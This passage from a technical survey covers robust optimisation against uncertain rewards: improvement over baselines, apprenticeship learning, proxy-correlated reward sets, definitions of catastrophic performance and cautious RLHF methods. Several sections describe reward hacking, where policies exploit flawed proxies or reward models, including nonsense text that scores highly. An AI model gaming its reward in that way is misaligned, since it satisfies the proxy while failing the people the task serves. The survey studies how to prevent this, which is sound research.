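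Petrik and colleagues make the same point for uncertain dynamics. In their example, the baseline makes a small mistake in a state that the model describes precisely, then takes the best action in a state whose outcome could be very good or very bad. The baseline returns 10 or −10. A policy that corrects the mistake returns 11 or −9, which is better by 1 in both cases. The cautious test rejects this policy because it compares the policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10.

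Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which works from past data, make a similar distinction between absolute and relative pessimism. An agent with absolute pessimism maximises its worst-case return over the models that fit the data. An agent with relative pessimism maximises its worst-case improvement over a reference policy, evaluating both policies in the same model. ATAC (2022) and ARMOR (2023) use relative pessimism. ATAC's reference is the policy that generated the data, while ARMOR lets the designer supply another. The distinction matters most when the designer has made the set of models too large. An agent with absolute pessimism can then choose a policy worse than the reference, as happened with maximin in the archive, whereas an exact solution under relative pessimism is never worse than the reference.

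Uncertain dynamics make the comparison much harder to compute. When only the rewards are uncertain, f and f_b are fixed and the adversary solves a linear problem. When the dynamics are uncertain, the adversary's choice of transition probabilities changes which states both policies visit, and a choice that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's even more. Petrik and colleagues prove that just computing the worst-case improvement of one given policy is then NP-hard, even if the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the rest.

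They also identify an easy case, in which the agent knows exactly what follows each of the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then a constant, and the problem reduces to ordinary worst-case planning, which the agent can do quickly. Their practical algorithm treats every case as if it were this one, setting the model error to zero for the baseline's actions and keeping the estimated error for all others. The agent therefore follows the baseline in states with little data, where every alternative looks poor in the worst case, and can switch to a better action in states with plenty of data. Earlier methods either accepted a new policy as a whole or went back to the baseline everywhere.

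Ignoring the error in the baseline's actions weakens the formal guarantee, because the true dynamics may fall outside the reduced set. Petrik and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that past data usually come from running the baseline, and that errors in its actions tend to affect both policies alike. In their tests on a simulated customer website, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, while trusting the estimated model could do much worse. They also simulated trading energy with a battery, where the agent knows the physics of charging but not how prices will move. The algorithm did best in most of these cases, though the comparison used only five runs.

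### Doing better than a demonstrator

The baseline can also be a person or program whose behaviour the agent observes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as a car's speed or its collisions. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Write μ(ψ) for the discounted feature totals that the apprentice's policy ψ earns on average, and μ_E for the expert's. The apprentice then solves

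$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\;\min_{w}\;\bigl(w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\bigr)$$

This is the improvement rule with the expert as the baseline. Syed and Schapire let the apprentice mix only deterministic policies, and the expert's policy may not be one of those, so they prove separately that v* is never negative. By the minimax theorem, v* is the same if the adversary chooses its weights first. The apprentice can then choose a deterministic policy that is optimal for those weights, since every Markov decision process has one, and this policy does at least as well as the expert.

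An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng made the apprentice match the expert's feature totals. This guarantees a return close to the expert's but also prevents the apprentice from doing much better. Under the worst-case rule, v* is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature. If the archive's three readings are the features and the current routine is the expert, matching reproduces the routine. The worst-case rule guarantees 15/7 more than the routine.

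The gain comes from knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad. A designer who doesn't know this can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The adversary can then give both versions equal weight, which makes every improvement worth nothing, so v* is 0. The agent also can do no better than imitate the expert if the designer assumes that the expert is optimal and keeps only the reward functions for which that is true, because no policy beats the expert under any of them.

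Syed and Schapire find the policy with a multiplicative-weights algorithm. In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current feature weights, which is ordinary planning, and then shrinks the weights most on the features where that policy did best relative to the expert. After T rounds, the apprentice draws one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the apprentice's return is at least the expert's plus v* − ε with high probability. The number of rounds that the proof requires grows with ln k, so going from ten features to a thousand triples it. Without an expert, the same algorithm with μ_E = 0 computes the plain maximin policy. A later method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning, can keep the comparison with a demonstrator while also using probabilities.

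### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Designers often have a proxy reward and a reasonable existing policy to use as a reference, but no list of features with known signs. The candidate set of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, needs only the proxy, the reference policy and a number r, which is the correlation every candidate must have with the proxy in the states the reference policy visits. An r near 1 means the designer trusts the proxy in those states, while one near 0 means the proxy gives almost no information about the true reward.

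For this set, the worst case has a formula. Divide the visitation frequencies by their total so that they add up to 1, and rescale the proxy P to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's visits. If the true reward has the same mean and standard deviation, it must have the form

$$R=r\,P+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

where U also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary controls only U. Let L(s, a) be the new policy's frequency divided by the reference policy's, so that L − 1 measures how far the agent departs from the reference at each pair. The average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits is the chi-squared divergence, χ². The part of this departure that follows the proxy contributes $\bar P_\pi^2$ to χ², where $\bar P_\pi$ is the new policy's average proxy reward. U can't affect that part, so the adversary does the most damage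 by pointing U directly against the rest. The worst-case improvement is therefore

$$r\,\bar P_\pi-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar P_\pi^{\,2}}$$

Liu and colleagues derive this expression differently and train the agent to maximise it. The expression is the lower bound on the true improvement mentioned earlier, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

The guaranteed improvement is positive only if $\bar P_\pi/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds √(1 − r²). This ratio is 1 if the agent shifts its visits exactly in line with the proxy, and 0 if the shift is unrelated to the proxy. It must exceed 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.92 at r = 0.4. With a weakly correlated proxy, the agent can therefore guarantee an improvement only through changes that raise the proxy and alter almost nothing else.

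Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². It therefore also penalises the part of the departure from the baseline that follows the proxy.

### Five environments

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in five simulated settings, training each policy on the proxy alone with five random seeds. The agent steers cars merging onto a highway, sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, doses insulin for a diabetic patient, waters tomatoes on a small grid, or writes a chatbot's replies. The table's first three numeric columns show returns under the true reward. The last two show worst-case returns under the candidate set, excluding visits to places the reference policy never went.

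| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Reference | ORPO | Max-min | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | Patient's costs replace health risk | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
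| Tomato | Bonus for standing at a sprinkler | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model replaces a large one | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min agent beat the reference policy under the true reward in all five environments. ORPO did worse than the reference in Pandemic, which counts as reward hacking under the definition Liu and colleagues use. But max-min's extra protection came with worse results than ORPO's in Traffic, Tomato and Chatbot.

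Max-min's worst-case results are weaker than the comparison with ORPO suggests. The reference policy returns exactly 0 under every candidate in this set, so it would have scored 0 in the last column, where all five max-min policies scored below 0. The rule's exact solution can't score below 0, so training didn't find it. The training method is only guaranteed to reach a point where small changes don't help, and it uses estimated visitation frequencies.

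A second version of the method did guarantee an improvement. It restricts the candidates to weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights, much as Syed and Schapire do. Under the worst such weights, it gained 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, where ORPO lost 0.69 and 2.41. But when Liu and colleagues measured again using the features of the true reward, some of which the agent had not seen in training, the gains became losses of 0.12 and 0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the designer's list of features covers those in the true reward.

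A designer can also use this version to see where the proxy is weak, because the worst-case weights are easy to read. For the max-min policy in Traffic, almost all the weight fell on headway, the distance between vehicles.

### Choosing the correlation, and places the reference never visits

The designer has to choose r, and there is no established method for doing so. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and report keeping the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 in Traffic, 0.7 in Pandemic, 0.9 in Glucose and 0.4 in both Tomato and Chatbot. This is an uncertain basis for choosing r, because a higher r makes the adversary milder, so scores at different values aren't directly comparable. And in Tomato, r = 0.2 had a better worst-case score than the 0.4 they used.

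The choice of r mattered a great deal. By the paper's figures, which give the true return at all nine values of r in every environment except Chatbot, the agent beat the reference policy in only 13 of 36 settings. The Tomato agent trained at r = 0.1 returned 0.13, when following the reference policy would have returned about 6. This happened even though a low r should be safe in theory, because it gives the agent little reason to leave the reference policy. The mathematical guarantee holds for any r that is not too high, provided the new policy earns more proxy reward than the reference policy. But it applies to the bound the agent actually achieves, and that bound was negative.

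Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of state-action pairs, computing a confidence interval for the correlation r, and using its lower end. They also propose, but have not tested, combining minimax regret over r with worst-case return. For each r, a policy's shortfall would be the gap between its worst-case return and the best worst-case return achievable at that r. The agent would choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

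The correlation also gives no information about rewards in places the reference policy never visits. The adversary can make rewards there as low as it likes, so an exact worst-case agent never goes there, even if the true rewards are higher. Avoiding these places is safe, but the agent has to recognise them. In the four settings other than Chatbot, the method estimates L, and in the larger ones it trains a neural network to tell the two policies' visits apart. The original ORPO code trained this network too little, and its agents strayed into unvisited places. Longer training reduced the straying in Traffic but raised the total training time in Glucose from about 7 hours to 37. In Pandemic and Glucose, the network found no unvisited pairs, which Liu and colleagues think may mean that it missed rare ones.

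The guarantee covers a wider range of behavior when the reference policy is less predictable. In Tomato, the reference policy took 10% of its actions at random to leave room for improvement.

### What should the baseline be?

In the archive, the choice of baseline determines whether the agent does nothing, follows the moderate plan or follows the ambitious plan, so a designer should give it at least as much thought as the choice of rule. Common baselines are inaction, current practice, a demonstrator's behaviour and what would happen if nobody deployed an agent.

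Inaction and no deployment are easy to confuse. If, without the agent, the archive's staff would keep running the tidying routine by hand, the no-deployment baseline is the current routine. An agent that takes over their job and then does nothing is therefore worse than no agent under two of the three readings.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that whether an agent helps or harms should be judged against not deploying it. Theorists usually measure an agent against the best achievable return, and sometimes against the return of the worst possible policy for the true reward. Neither comparison shows whether the agent did harm. An agent can fall well short of the best and still help. In the archive, the current routine has a regret of 7 under the order reading but leaves the owners 3 better off than doing nothing would. The ambitious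 plan has nearly the same regret, 8, under the preservation reading, but leaves them 8 worse off than doing nothing would.

The worst possible policy is the one a capable and malicious agent would choose. The usual worry about misaligned AI is that it pursues some other goal and causes a catastrophe as a side effect, as people do to animals when they cut down a rainforest. That outcome is terrible but still far better than deliberate torture, so a policy can score well above the worst case and still be catastrophic.

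Falling below the baseline isn't always a catastrophe either. A robot that knocks over a vase has done harm, but not much. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the return of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, it is the simplest possible random sequence of states that is independent of the reward function. In the building game Minecraft, it might fill each block of the world at random, which would leave no trace of a city that a player had spent years on. Write V^∅ for the value without an agent and V^⊥ for the orthogonal value. A performance V is η-catastrophic if

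$$V\le V^{\emptyset}-\eta\,(V^{\emptyset}-V^{\perp})$$

so η measures how much of the benefit of past and continuing human effort the agent destroys.

They calculate both values for a small grid world in which people gradually move the state towards a cell they like. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good state that people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would go on to make. In this model, the agent takes over control of the state from the people, so an agent that always stayed put would get only the 4.1 and lose nearly half of the baseline value.

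These values are averages over the designer's uncertainty, so calculating them requires probabilities that the three rules do not use. They are better suited to judging an agent than to choosing its policy.

Marklund and colleagues also review other baselines. Using an agent that always hands its decisions to a person is close to not deploying one. An agent that acts at random is nearly harmless in Minecraft but could be disastrous elsewhere, so its score means different things in different settings. A freely chosen reference policy, as in the work on correlated proxies, may be so good that an agent can do worse without causing harm.

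### Faults that the agent inherits

The guarantee is relative, so a bad baseline makes it weak. The moderate plan beats the routine under the preservation reading only because the routine damages the archive more. Owners who care about preservation still lose 1, and an agent that follows the rule accepts that loss. Similarly, an apprentice whose demonstrator drives dangerously can satisfy the rule by driving slightly less dangerously.

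One remedy is to require improvement over several baselines at once. If the archive's agent must do as well as both the routine and doing nothing, its benchmark is 3 under order, 1 under ease of finding and 0 under preservation. No policy reaches all three. The agent does best by following the moderate plan with probability 3/7 and otherwise doing nothing, but it could still fall short of the benchmark by 3/7. Adding the second baseline therefore removes the guarantee of never doing worse. If the designer adds every policy as a baseline, the rule becomes minimax regret.

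Updating the baseline helps only up to a point. Once the owners adopt the moderate plan, it becomes the new baseline, and no policy beats it under every reading. The agent then departs from that plan only once the owners have ruled out both ease of finding and one of the other two readings.

### Caution about one's own difference

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) raises a deeper objection. It distinguishes between people who want the world to be better and people who want to make a difference themselves, for example when donors choose between charities. The difference someone makes is the gap between the outcome of their action and the outcome if they did nothing. Maximising the average difference causes little trouble. But the paper argues that people who share a purpose can defeat it if they are cautious about the difference they personally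 make, whether they are averse to known risks or to ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unclear. Maximising the worst-case improvement over inaction is an extreme case of ambiguity aversion.

In the archive example, suppose one agent can only sort the files and another can only build an index. As before, sorting returns 3 if the owners want order and −1 if they want things to be easy to find, while indexing returns −1 and 3. If both agents work, the owners gain 2 in either case. But each agent's contribution could be −1, so under the improvement rule both stay idle, and the owners miss a guaranteed gain of 2. This holds even if the first agent knows that the second is building the index, because the index is then part of its baseline and sorting could still lower the return by 1. An agent that applied maximin to the total return would start sorting, since this raises the guaranteed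 total from −1 to 2.

A designer who controls both agents can fix this by applying the rule to their joint policy, which improves on joint inaction by 2. That doesn't work if the agents have different owners who can't coordinate.

Greaves and colleagues also doubt that "doing nothing" is always well defined, though they accept it for the sake of argument. They conclude that such preferences can't express pure benevolence, but leave open whether other considerations might justify them. One such consideration applies to an agent working for particular people. A hospital that replaces its treatment policy is responsible for the patients who do worse because of the change, and Petrik and colleagues note that managers rarely allow an untested policy without some assurance about how it compares with the current one.

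## Training language models on an uncertain learned reward

The designers of a chatbot can rarely write down what makes a reply good, so they learn it from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the designers fit a reward model that scores replies to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The score is only a proxy reward, and training moves the chatbot towards replies unlike the ones that people compared. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) starts from a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the proxy reward kept rising during training while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell.

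RLHF is simpler than the planning problems above in one respect. If a complete reply counts as one action, each prompt is a single decision, and a policy is a set of probabilities for the possible replies. The candidate set contains the reward functions that fit the comparisons well enough.

### A separate zero for every prompt

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer reply y to reply y′ for a prompt x is

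$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all replies to a prompt changes no predictions. The number can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only replies to the same prompt. More data doesn't determine this number. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same fact to train a chatbot without a separate reward model. It writes the reward as a term that depends on the reply plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the second term cancels when people compare two replies.

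Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that the cancellation fails if people compare unfinished replies, because the unknown term then varies with the point the reply has reached. They instead treat a preference as a judgement of regret, which is how far a step falls short of the best way to continue. This is a theory of how people compare replies, and it doesn't determine which policy to choose when several reward functions fit the comparisons.

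As in the archive's table, the constant can affect the choice only when there are several reward functions. Suppose one of the archive's owners asks a chatbot how to arrange some old letters, and the chatbot can give three replies. Two reward models, A and B, fit the comparisons equally well, and a cautious designer rates each reply by the lower of its two scores.

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Lower score | Lower score with B + 5 | Lower score with B − 5 |
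| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The chatbot gives the second reply under B's original scores. Adding 5 to all of B's scores makes it give the first reply, and subtracting 5 makes it give the third. Comparing replies can't reveal which version of B is right. If the candidate set includes every shifted version, maximin again can't rank the options until the designer chooses a zero point, this time for each prompt.

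### Subtracting what the reference model earns

An obvious zero point is the reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. For each candidate reward function, the designer subtracts the reference model's average reward on the same prompt, which cancels the unknown constant. This is the improvement rule with the reference model as the baseline. Relative pessimism and the work on correlated proxies both use it. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) likewise defines a policy's gain as its proxy reward minus the reference model's.

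If the reference model picks among the three replies at random, A's scores become 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3, and B's become −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3. Any gain under either A or B is then an equal loss under the other. The best guaranteed improvement is therefore zero, which the chatbot can achieve by keeping its old policy.

The designer has to do the subtraction on each reward model's scores before combining them. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes an arbitrary constant from a single reward model's scores. But if the designer has already taken the lower of two models' scores for each reply, the models' constants have influenced which reply scores best, and subtracting an average afterwards doesn't undo that.

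### The KL penalty as a worst-case rule

The reference model also appears in the standard RLHF objective, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a guard against errors in the reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The prompt is fixed here, so the formula leaves it out. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the chatbot puts more probability on replies that the reference model rarely gives. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y) times e^{r(y)/λ}.

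This penalty looks like a simple brake on change, but Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that it is also a maximin rule. Suppose an adversary may lower the reward of each reply by Δ(y), or raise it if Δ(y) is negative, within the limit

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\lambda}\le 1$$

The adversary does the most damage with Δ(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This choice meets the limit exactly, because the sum becomes the sum of the chatbot's own probabilities, which is 1. The average loss is then λ times the KL divergence. No other choice costs more, since by Jensen's inequality

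$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Bigl(\frac{\Delta(y)}{\lambda}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Bigr)\;\le\;\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\lambda}\;\le\;0$$

Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case return over these errors.

With model A's scores of 3, 2 and 0, a reference model that picks at random, and λ = 1, the best policy gives the replies probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.75 and raises the others by 0.25 and 2.25. Every reply is then worth 2.25, so the chatbot cannot gain by changing its probabilities. A larger λ allows larger errors and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The reference model is the safe option in this game because no error within the limit can lower its average reward.

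However, the protection guarantees a level of return, so it depends on where the reward's zero is set. Suppose the true rewards are 2.25, 2.25 and 12.25. These are within the limit, and the chatbot earns about 2.6, more than the guaranteed 2.25, but the reference model would have earned about 5.6. Adding a large enough constant to any reward function brings it within the limit, so the penalty by itself guarantees no improvement over the reference model. Brekelmans and colleagues similarly warn that a bonus for randomness and a KL penalty towards a uniform reference protect against different sets of errors, even though they lead to the same policy.

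A designer can fix this by considering only errors that leave the reference model's average reward unchanged. For such errors, the penalised score minus the reference model's proxy reward is a guaranteed gain, here 2.25 − 1.67 = 0.58.

Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty a last resort because the chatbot still optimises a flawed proxy, only within a smaller region. They also note that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty. The equivalence weakens the first part of this criticism, since the penalty amounts to a worst-case correction of the reward. Their own method differs from the penalty in the set of errors it guards against and in its use of regret.

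### An error budget for each prompt

Users differ in what they like, so Wang and colleagues begin with probability distributions over reward functions. The true distribution may be any that lies within a given Wasserstein distance of the learned reward, where the distance measures how much reward somebody would have to move to turn one into the other. A policy's expected return depends only on the average reward of each reply, so this reduces to a simple candidate set. If the proxy scores for a prompt are r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ, the true ones are r̂ᵢ + Δᵢ, where the errors satisfy

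$$\sum_i |\Delta_i|\le\delta$$

The budget δ is the total error the designer allows for one prompt. If the policy is flexible enough to treat each prompt separately, the problem splits into one problem per prompt.

Under maximin, the adversary spends the entire budget on the reply that the chatbot gives most often, so the chatbot maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

Under minimax regret, the adversary instead raises the reward of a single reply i and compares the chatbot with a rival that always gives that reply. The rival gains δ and the chatbot gains only δπᵢ, so the worst-case regret is

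$$\max_i\bigl\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\bigr\}-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

The dangerous replies are those with a high proxy score and a low probability. Computing minimax regret is NP-hard for a general region of reward functions, but here the designer needs to check only one rival per reply.

The solution uses a threshold t. Every reply except the top-scoring one gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its score is above t and 0 otherwise, and the top-scoring reply gets the remaining probability. The starting value of t is the one at which the scores above t exceed it by a total of δ. If those scores fall short of the top score by more than δ in total, t is raised until the scores still above it fall short by at most δ in total.

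With model A's scores of 3, 2 and 0 and a budget of 2, the starting level t is 1.5, because the top two scores exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The second reply is the only other one above t, and it scores 1 less than the top reply. That gap is within the budget, so t stays at 1.5. The first reply gets probability 1.5/2 = 3/4 and the second gets 0.5/2 = 1/4. Maximin splits the probability equally between these two replies.

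| Probabilities of the three replies | Proxy reward | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 (minimax regret) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (maximin) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1 | 2.67 |

The worst-case returns exist only because this candidate set excludes large shifts of all the scores together. Including those shifts would not change the regrets.

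### Hedging instead of inaction

In the archive, an agent following maximin did nothing. Here there is no row of zeros to retreat to, so caution means spreading the probability over more replies. Even a polite refusal would be one more reply with an uncertain score. Both rules hedge, and both hedge more as the budget grows:

| Budget | Maximin | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
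| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5/8, 3/8, 0 |
| 10 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 14/30, 11/30, 5/30 |

As the budget grows, the maximin policy changes in jumps and becomes exactly uniform once the budget passes 5. Minimax regret changes the policy gradually and only approaches uniform, so higher-scoring replies get more probability at every finite budget. The maximin penalty depends only on the largest probability, not on the order of the replies.

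For a language model, neither limit is safe in the ordinary sense. Choosing uniformly among all possible texts would produce gibberish, whereas a very strong KL penalty returns the chatbot to its reference model. The budget also treats errors on familiar and bizarre replies as equally likely, although reward models are least reliable on replies unlike their training data. With a small budget, both rules therefore still give a large share of the probability to the highest-scoring text, even if it is nonsense that exploits the reward model.

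Wang and colleagues partly deal with this by letting the budget grow with the chatbot's KL divergence from its initial version. They justify this with an inequality that bounds the proxy's average error by the divergence plus a term that doesn't change during training. The objective itself has no KL penalty.

### When the proxy ranks replies correctly

People's comparisons mostly provide information about order, so a reward model may rank replies well even if its numbers are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy has no ties and the true reward is an increasing function of it, the minimax regret policy gets at least as much true reward as the maximin policy for any budget. This is because, for every j, the regret policy gives the top j replies at least as much total probability. In the example, it gives the best reply a probability of 3/4, compared with 1/2 under maximin.

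The theorem compares the two kinds of caution when the proxy ranks the replies correctly. Neither is needed in that case, because the chatbot does best by always giving the top-scoring reply. If the proxy ranks the first two replies in the wrong order, the result can reverse. For example, true rewards of 2, 3 and 0 are within the budget of 2, and under them the regret policy earns 2.25 and the maximin policy earns 2.5.

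A second comparison accounts for which replies the training data cover. The error bound for maximin depends on how heavily the best policy relies on rare replies, while the bound for minimax regret depends on how much that policy differs from its plausible rivals. Any reliance on rare replies that these policies share cancels out of the regret bound, which can make it much smaller than the maximin bound. But a single rival that relies on very rare replies can make it larger.

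### A test with a small chatbot

In practice, the designer can't list every reply to find the one with the worst regret. Wang and colleagues therefore sample 16 replies to each prompt and replace the maximum by a smoothed version. Each reply earns its proxy score plus a bonus of δσᵢ, where the weight σᵢ is proportional to

$$e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$$

and the temperature τ controls the smoothing. The bonus goes mainly to replies with high scores that the chatbot seldom gives. GRPO then runs as usual on the adjusted scores. A simpler "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one sampled reply.

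The chatbot was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with about half a billion parameters. It trained for 300 updates on prompts from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with replies of at most 128 tokens. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model was the evaluator. The two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The researchers averaged five runs with different random seeds and recorded the highest evaluator reward each method reached, measured as a gain over the chatbot's reward before training. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards.

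| Method | Peak evaluator reward | Proxy reward at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret, smoothed, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, hard version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The maximin method did much worse than using no protection. The best regret method improved on GRPO despite a lower proxy reward, as a method that avoids exploiting the proxy should. The hard version of the regret method did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so the best version's lead depended on smoothing and the growing budget as well as on the use of regret. The paper describes a search over 20 combinations of settings for the winning version but no similar search for maximin.

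A reward model judged the replies instead of people, and the proxy had learned from 20,000 pairs labelled by that evaluator. The experiment therefore measures how well each method copes with the proxy's errors in imitating the evaluator, and people may disagree with both models in ways that don't resemble those errors. Wang and colleagues also used stronger reward models to calibrate the initial error budget and tune the other settings, but a designer who had such a model could train on it directly. Stopping training at the peak also requires the evaluator, because the proxy reward alone doesn't show when to stop.

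The runs also didn't use a KL penalty, the most common safeguard, so the results don't show whether minimax regret beats it. The benefit depends on how accurate the proxy is. With a larger reward model that agreed with the evaluator on 95.2% of pairs, the methods finished closer together because there was little error left to guard against.

### Several reward models at once

Before this work, the usual way to be cautious was to train several reward models and compare their scores. In 2024, Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They found that the last two, which are the cautious ones, reduced exploitation of the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year but noted that the models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, in which case their scores agree but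 are wrong.

Taking the lowest score is maximin against an adversary who can switch models between replies, much like the adversary who switched reward functions between steps. With the original scores from models A and B, this method picks the second reply, which guarantees a score of 1, although tossing a coin between the first and third replies would average 1.5 under either model.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three methods from one formula. An adversary chooses how much weight to give each of the K models and pays λ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting score for a reply is

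$$-\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\lambda}\Bigr)$$

As λ increases from near zero, the formula's result moves from the lowest of the models' scores to their average. If the scores are normally distributed, the result equals their average minus 1/(2λ) times their variance.

Suppose eight of ten models score a reply at 2 and two score it at −2. The average is 1.2. With λ = 1 the formula gives −0.46, because the two low scores outweigh the eight high ones. With λ = 0.25 it gives −1.6, while the variance version gives about −4.5, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because a handful of models gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

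They also derive an optimistic version by reversing the signs, so that uncertainty raises the score, and the same reply now gets 1.78. This version follows from averaging over the possible rewards in a particular probabilistic model of the task, whereas the pessimistic one follows from assuming an adversary, and the mathematics doesn't determine which assumption fits.

In all these methods, each model may add its own constant to its scores for a prompt, so part of the apparent disagreement between models may come from these constants and contain no information about the replies. Wang and colleagues rescaled each model's scores before combining them, which corrects a model's overall level but doesn't necessarily remove a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. In their experiment, the average of five models reached a peak evaluator reward of 0.94 and the variance version reached 1.00,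 both below plain GRPO. However, the ensembles were built from small general-purpose language models, so weak reward models may explain the result as well as the method does.

*RewardUQ* (2026) supports this reading. It compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and starting point matter most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the comparison suggests that models already tuned to score replies would have worked better.

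### Results for and against caution

Many of these methods share a form described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), in which the designer replaces the proxy score r̂ with r̂ − λs, where s measures uncertainty and λ sets how conservative the chatbot is. It is still an open question when λ should be above zero.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the simplest argument for caution. In its example, one reply scores slightly higher than another, but its score is much less certain. A chatbot that maximizes the proxy reward would choose the uncertain reply, while a cautious one would avoid the risk and give up almost no expected reward. The example is persuasive because the scores are so close. If the gap were larger, the choice would depend on how bad a mistake could be.

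Much of the recent debate concerns best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N replies and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This is optimistic, because a larger N makes it more likely that the winning reply owes its score to an error in the proxy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that subtracting an uncertainty penalty improves on best-of-N in a simplified model, but states that the model is not meant as a realistic picture of language or reward models.

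Hsu and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution varies by prompt. If high-scoring replies are rare, they are worth searching for, and too much caution wastes the search. If many replies score near the maximum, best-of-N tends to pick replies with extreme scores, where the proxy may be badly wrong, so caution helps. Their method uses the sampled scores to estimate which case applies and adjusts its caution to match. It did better than fixed rules in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

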